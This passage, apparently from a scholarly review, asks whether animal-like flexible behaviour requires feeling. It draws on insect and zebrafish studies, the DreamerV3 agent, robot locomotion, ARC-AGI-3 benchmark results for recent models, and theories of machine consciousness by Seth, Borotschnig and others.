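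Birch recommends identifying abilities that depend on consciousness in people, then testing whether they also go together in invertebrates. One method is masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people don't notice the first. Suppose masking stopped bees from learning across a time gap, combining features and revising values, all at about the same display speed, but left simpler learning intact. If it did the same in people, that would be evidence that conscious perception supports the same group of abilities in both. *Insect Consciousness* notes that such tests make sense only if different kinds of brain can produce consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness is identical with activity in particular human brain regions would not accept the comparison.

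Jablonka and Ginsburg make stronger predictions. They expect masking to prevent unlimited associative learning, but not more limited learning, in people and other animals. They also expect patients with blindsight to fail at unlimited associative learning in their blind field. These predictions could show the theory to be wrong. But if masking had the predicted effect, the result would be as hard to interpret as Skora and colleagues' result, because masking may weaken the signal as well as prevent awareness of it.

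Both the hypothesis and the predictions are about perceiving a stimulus consciously, which isn't the same as finding it pleasant or unpleasant. A parallel hypothesis about affect would be that an animal learns more, or more flexibly, from a felt reward than from an unfelt one of the same size. Researchers could test this in people by comparing how they learn from food the participants enjoy and from nutrients delivered unnoticed into the gut. If people learned from both but adapted faster when they had enjoyed the food, feeling might well help without being necessary. The researchers would still have to rule out that people adapted faster because the taste itself gave the brain earlier and more detailed information.

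## What present artificial agents show

The most direct argument that flexible behaviour doesn't require feeling is that some existing machines have skills that animals have, but feel nothing. If a machine does have such a skill and feels nothing, then that skill doesn't require feeling.

Walter's tortoises mostly lacked the flexibility in dispute, but recent machines have made it much easier to defend the first premise, that machines can behave as flexibly as animals. The second premise, that these machines lack affect, is no easier to defend, and some of the changes that make machines more capable also weaken the reasons for denying that they feel.

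### Gathering, walking and grasping

Machines that copy recordings of animals provide little evidence on this question, and less than agents that learn by trial and error. For example, the model fly that walks and flies in a physics simulator learned partly by imitating the recorded movements of real flies. It shows that a program can move a body as a fly does, but the program didn't have to work out where to go or why.

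DreamerV3 is an artificial agent that Danijar Hafner and his colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. It learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from each action, and then practises on predicted outcomes. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. A third, the actor, learns to choose actions that lead to situations with high estimated reward. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks using the same settings for all of them.

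DreamerV3's hardest task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a video game that generates a new landscape for each game. The player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and then iron, and dig deep underground. DreamerV3 learned without recordings of human players. It earned one point for each of 12 stages along the way, lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it lost, and regained that amount for each heart it recovered. Every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. The task requires gathering resources over a long chain of actions, and its points combine progress and health on the same kind of scale that the simulated rat used to add up food, cold and danger.

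Real robots have learned to cope with unfamiliar ground and with being pushed. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and his colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller for a four-legged robot. The robot then completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. When snow or tall grass distorted its sensor readings of the ground's shape, it relied more on what it sensed through its legs. In the same year, Philipp Wu and his colleagues trained a real four-legged robot with an earlier version of Dreamer, without using a simulator. It learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

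General-purpose AI models can now control robots too. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that its model Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots better than earlier Claude models, even in tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. The robots solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics test on which the previous best was 20% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

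These models learned a great deal from human writing, so their skills may come partly from people who had feelings. That is relevant to whether flexible behaviour could have arisen in a world without feeling, but less relevant to the claim that no mechanism can be flexible without affect, because that claim is about what the machine itself needs.

### Exploring without instructions

The best recent evidence on exploration comes from the small puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones. To make sure that luck wasn't enough, the designers required that programs acting at random for a million steps solve no level after the introductory one.

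The score depends on how many actions the player takes. The designers tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than that median. An earlier version of the contest penalised long searches less. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), it ranked programs by the number of levels they completed, counted actions only to break ties, and let a program take up to 96,000 steps in one game.

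People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports that the best AI model scored 0.51% in March 2026. But scores rose quickly after July.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
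| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also explains the two setups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, so some of the early failures were failures of memory. An animal doesn't forget its train of thought after every step, so the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison. A system can also do well outside the standard setup without help from OpenAI.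 Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of a separate competition, whose winning programs can all run offline, scored 72.56%.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, listing the objects, the rules it had worked out and the next steps of its plan. ARC Prize also tested it in a setup where it could write and run programs. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Avoiding a moving enemy while looking for a way through is at least a simple form of escape.

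So the first premise is now secure for exploring and solving problems in a small, unfamiliar world. This counts somewhat against Solms's view that an animal needs feeling when none of its usual responses works, because the games are designed to create that kind of situation. He could reply that Astra feels its uncertainty, or that the uncertainty has to concern the agent's own needs. The second reply fits his theory better, since Astra has no hunger or shortage of air to estimate, but he would then be conceding that an agent can explore skilfully without the kind of uncertainty he considers important.

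### What the games leave out

Nothing in each game changes until the player moves, whereas a mouse under a looming shadow has to decide before the predator arrives. The player has no body to maintain, and losing a level takes away nothing the model needs to run. ARC Prize itself notes that the rules are deterministic and the goals closed-ended. A real patch of berries, by contrast, might be empty on one visit and full on the next.

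The ARC Prize Foundation's paper says that players must set goals using their "own intrinsic drive" as well as clues from the game. The test measures whether they can discover the goal that a designer chose, so the games are a good version of the new problem, one of the four tests of flexibility. Their changing levels also have something in common with reversal learning. But the games don't test outcome devaluation or a conflict between needs, because winning doesn't lose value once the player has won enough, and no need of the player's own competes with it. Homeostatic agents such as Keramati and Gutkin's can deal with both, but only in very simple worlds.

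The costs also differ greatly. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a 90-minute session of about nine games would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. The comparison is rough because the model's price covers more than power, but low energy use was one of the animal abilities that Zador and colleagues wanted machines to match.

None of these systems combines the skills over a lifetime, as a mouse does with one brain. DreamerV3's method is general, but the researchers trained a separate agent for each kind of task. The robot in the Alps had finished learning before the hike began. Astra's notes last for one game. An ordinary cleaning robot comes closer in one respect, because it looks after itself for years in a limited way. As Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous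 Systems*, it avoids obstacles, maps a room, monitors its battery and returns to its charger. It can do hardly anything else.

An engineer could try to join the pieces, and nothing in these results suggests that would be impossible. But the results so far are also consistent with the view that feeling is the common currency for comparing needs. On Cabanac's or Veit's view, the hard part is deciding when to stop digging for diamonds and look for shelter, and an animal uses feeling to make that comparison. DreamerV3 did weigh health against progress, but its designers fixed how much each counted. An agent that balanced a dozen needs for years in a changing world would be a much better test.

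### Life and something to lose

If someone built this agent, whether it showed flexibility without affect would depend on the second premise. Anil Seth's biological naturalism offers the most general reason to accept that premise. Seth thinks we are too ready to expect consciousness in intelligent machines because intelligence and consciousness go together in us. A program can move from one computer to another because what it does is separate from the hardware. Seth argues that what a brain does can't be separated as neatly from what it is made of, because what a neuron does is bound up with how it keeps itself alive.

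The brain predicts the state of the heart, lungs and gut in order to control them, and Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this control feels to the animal. Because the body's cells continually rebuild themselves, he thinks feeling may depend on life all the way down to metabolism. He compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. If he is right, Astra and DreamerV3 feel nothing, however well they play.

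The comparison with a storm holds only if feeling is like being wet, which functionalists dispute. They think that a mind depends on how its processes are organised, and they believe that feeling is more like calculating, which a simulated calculator really does. If plants and bacteria feel nothing, being alive isn't enough for feeling, and we need to know which feature of living animals makes the difference. Sinmez and colleagues describe a distinction by Klatzmann and Doerig. Biology might be necessary for consciousness in itself, or it might matter because of the information processing it makes possible. Experiments can investigate the second possibility, but if it is correct, a machine that achieved the same processing in some other way might feel. Only the first would rule out feeling in every machine that isn't alive, and it is much harder to test.

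Another reason to deny that machines feel is that they have "nothing to lose", as Damasio says. This applies well to Astra, which doesn't get hungry or injured. But an agent without needs also can't show how it would handle a conflict between them. If engineers give it an energy supply to maintain and a body to protect, it may learn to handle such conflicts, but it will then have something to lose. A critic could fairly object that a Minecraft character's needs are only simulated, but this objection is less convincing for a robot that would stop working if it misjudged its battery level.

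Better performance can also weaken the second premise more generally. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 perspectives on consciousness with expert judgements about 206 features, such as whether a system is carbon-based or has a model of itself. The evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and it was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. One of the features is performance on an older set of ARC puzzles, which counts as a sign of intelligence, and intelligence matters to consciousness on some of the perspectives. On those perspectives, getting better at such puzzles slightly weakens the case that a machine is unfeeling, even as it strengthens the case that the machine is flexible. The results are about consciousness in general, so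 they don't show how likely a 2026 model is to feel pleasure or displeasure.

### Emotion-like control by design

Instead of asking whether an existing machine feels, an engineer could try to leave out whatever might make it feel. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, a paper revised in March 2026, designs a controller that uses something like emotions but follows four restrictions:

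- no shared workspace where different parts of the system can reuse any kind of information
- no representations of its own internal states as such
- no life story that links separate episodes
- no learning that adjusts several modules together.

The first comes from global workspace theories and the second from higher-order theories, according to which being consciously afraid requires representing oneself as afraid. The others are meant to stop similar features from developing by a less direct route.

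Borotschnig's example is an agent in a crowd, with needs for both company and independence. It first classifies its situation, for example as "moderately crowded". It then computes values for valence, arousal and drive from its current needs, and these favour broad policies such as seeking company, avoiding others or resting. A memory search for similar situations gives it their average emotional tone and a hint about which policies worked, but not the episodes themselves. Borotschnig calls this summary a "hunch". The agent combines the hunch with the policies its needs favour, acts, evaluates the outcome and stores the result.

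Suppose loneliness gives a hint of 0.6 in favour of seeking company. The agent's memory contains four attempts to do this in similar crowds, with one success (+1) and three failures (−1 each), which average −0.5. The program also calculates a hint from the combined emotional state, but without it the total is 0.1, which slightly favours approaching the crowd. If the agent becomes lonelier and the first hint rises to 0.9, the total rises to 0.4.

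This clearly demonstrates that needs and emotional memories can guide behaviour without the four features. Borotschnig doesn't claim it proves the absence of feeling, and says that following the restrictions doesn't guarantee that a system isn't conscious. The restrictions target access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Panksepp and Solms trace feeling to old circuits deep in the brain, which work without a cortical workspace or thoughts about oneself. On their theories, following the four restrictions would give us little reason to think that the agent feels nothing. Seth might also think it feels nothing, but his reason would be that it isn't alive.

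The design is also too simple to establish the first premise. The agent learns when to seek or flee, but the designer provides the movements that carry out each policy, and the rest of the controller doesn't change while it runs. The agent doesn't predict the outcomes of its actions. If one lever brought pellets and another brought grain, and the agent had just eaten its fill of pellets, it couldn't work out that only the first lever had become less worthwhile.

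Borotschnig describes how demand for more capable agents pushes designers towards the features that the restrictions exclude. Designers have reason to use a shared hub to coordinate several senses, longer memories to handle long tasks, and joint training of the whole system to improve learning. The best agents have already moved in this direction. Borotschnig says that modules shouldn't share content such as general-purpose notes or the rich internal states of a world model, but Astra relies on such notes, and DreamerV3's actor and critic both work from the state of its world model. Sinmez and colleagues describe a study by Gurnee and colleagues that found workspace-like representations inside large language models. Changing these representations altered what the models reported and how they reasoned, but had much less effect on the routine processes tested. Unlike the workspace that many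 theorists propose for the brain, this one passes information forwards through the model's layers without sending it back.

This evidence doesn't rule out an animal-level agent that follows the restrictions. A larger controller with better modules might achieve much of an animal's flexibility. At present, though, the machines that explore well seem to break the restrictions, and nobody has shown that the controller that follows them can explore well.

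### When the right evaluation might be enough

A functionalist can reject the second premise without supposing that every program feels. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) collects 13 conditions that researchers have linked to felt pleasure or pain. One is that pain is an internal signal used for learning at the cognitive level. Another distinguishes a "liking" critic, which determines value and valenced experience, from a "wanting" actor, which updates what the system does. DreamerV3 has a critic and an actor with similar roles. If this condition were sufficient for feeling, DreamerV3 would not be an example of competence without affect.

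Campero doesn't say that any of the conditions is sufficient, and some theories require much more, such as a hierarchical representation of the self. A functionalist could therefore say that DreamerV3 feels nothing because it lacks part of the right organisation. They would then have to name the missing part, and we could ask whether an agent needs it to be as flexible as an animal. A workspace, for example, might be both necessary for that flexibility and sufficient for feeling, or engineers might find a way to achieve the flexibility without one.

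DreamerV3's critic helps to train the actor, but the trained actor can choose actions without it. If any feeling occurred in the critic's evaluation, the agent might have needed that feeling to learn to mine iron, but could go on mining without it. Dickinson and Balleine say something similar about rats, whose stored values they take to be free of affect. But an agent that has stopped learning is less flexible, because it can't adjust to changes that its training didn't prepare it for.

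In a review published in October 2026, Sinmez and colleagues argue that building a function into a machine shows neither that the machine feels nor that the corresponding process is unnecessary in a conscious animal. They use machines to find alternative explanations of behaviour, without assuming that the machines are unconscious. For example, they accept that a program can learn from feedback or regulate its needs, but leave open whether it experiences either.

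One of the experiments they describe shows why the second half of their claim is right. Thirty seconds of flowing water made young zebrafish more active for several minutes and more responsive to faint movements they saw. When researchers destroyed a group of serotonin-producing neurons, the flow no longer made the fish more responsive, although they still saw and swam normally. A programmer could get the same effect by turning up a robot's visual sensitivity for a few minutes after its water sensor was triggered. The robot would show that the effect doesn't require serotonin, but the fish would still need those neurons. Similarly, a robot that chose between food and safety without feeling would show that not every agent needs feeling to make such choices, but a mouse might still need it.

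Researchers could test the second point for the neurons by removing them and checking that the fish could still see and swim, but nobody knows how to run the same test on a mouse's feelings.
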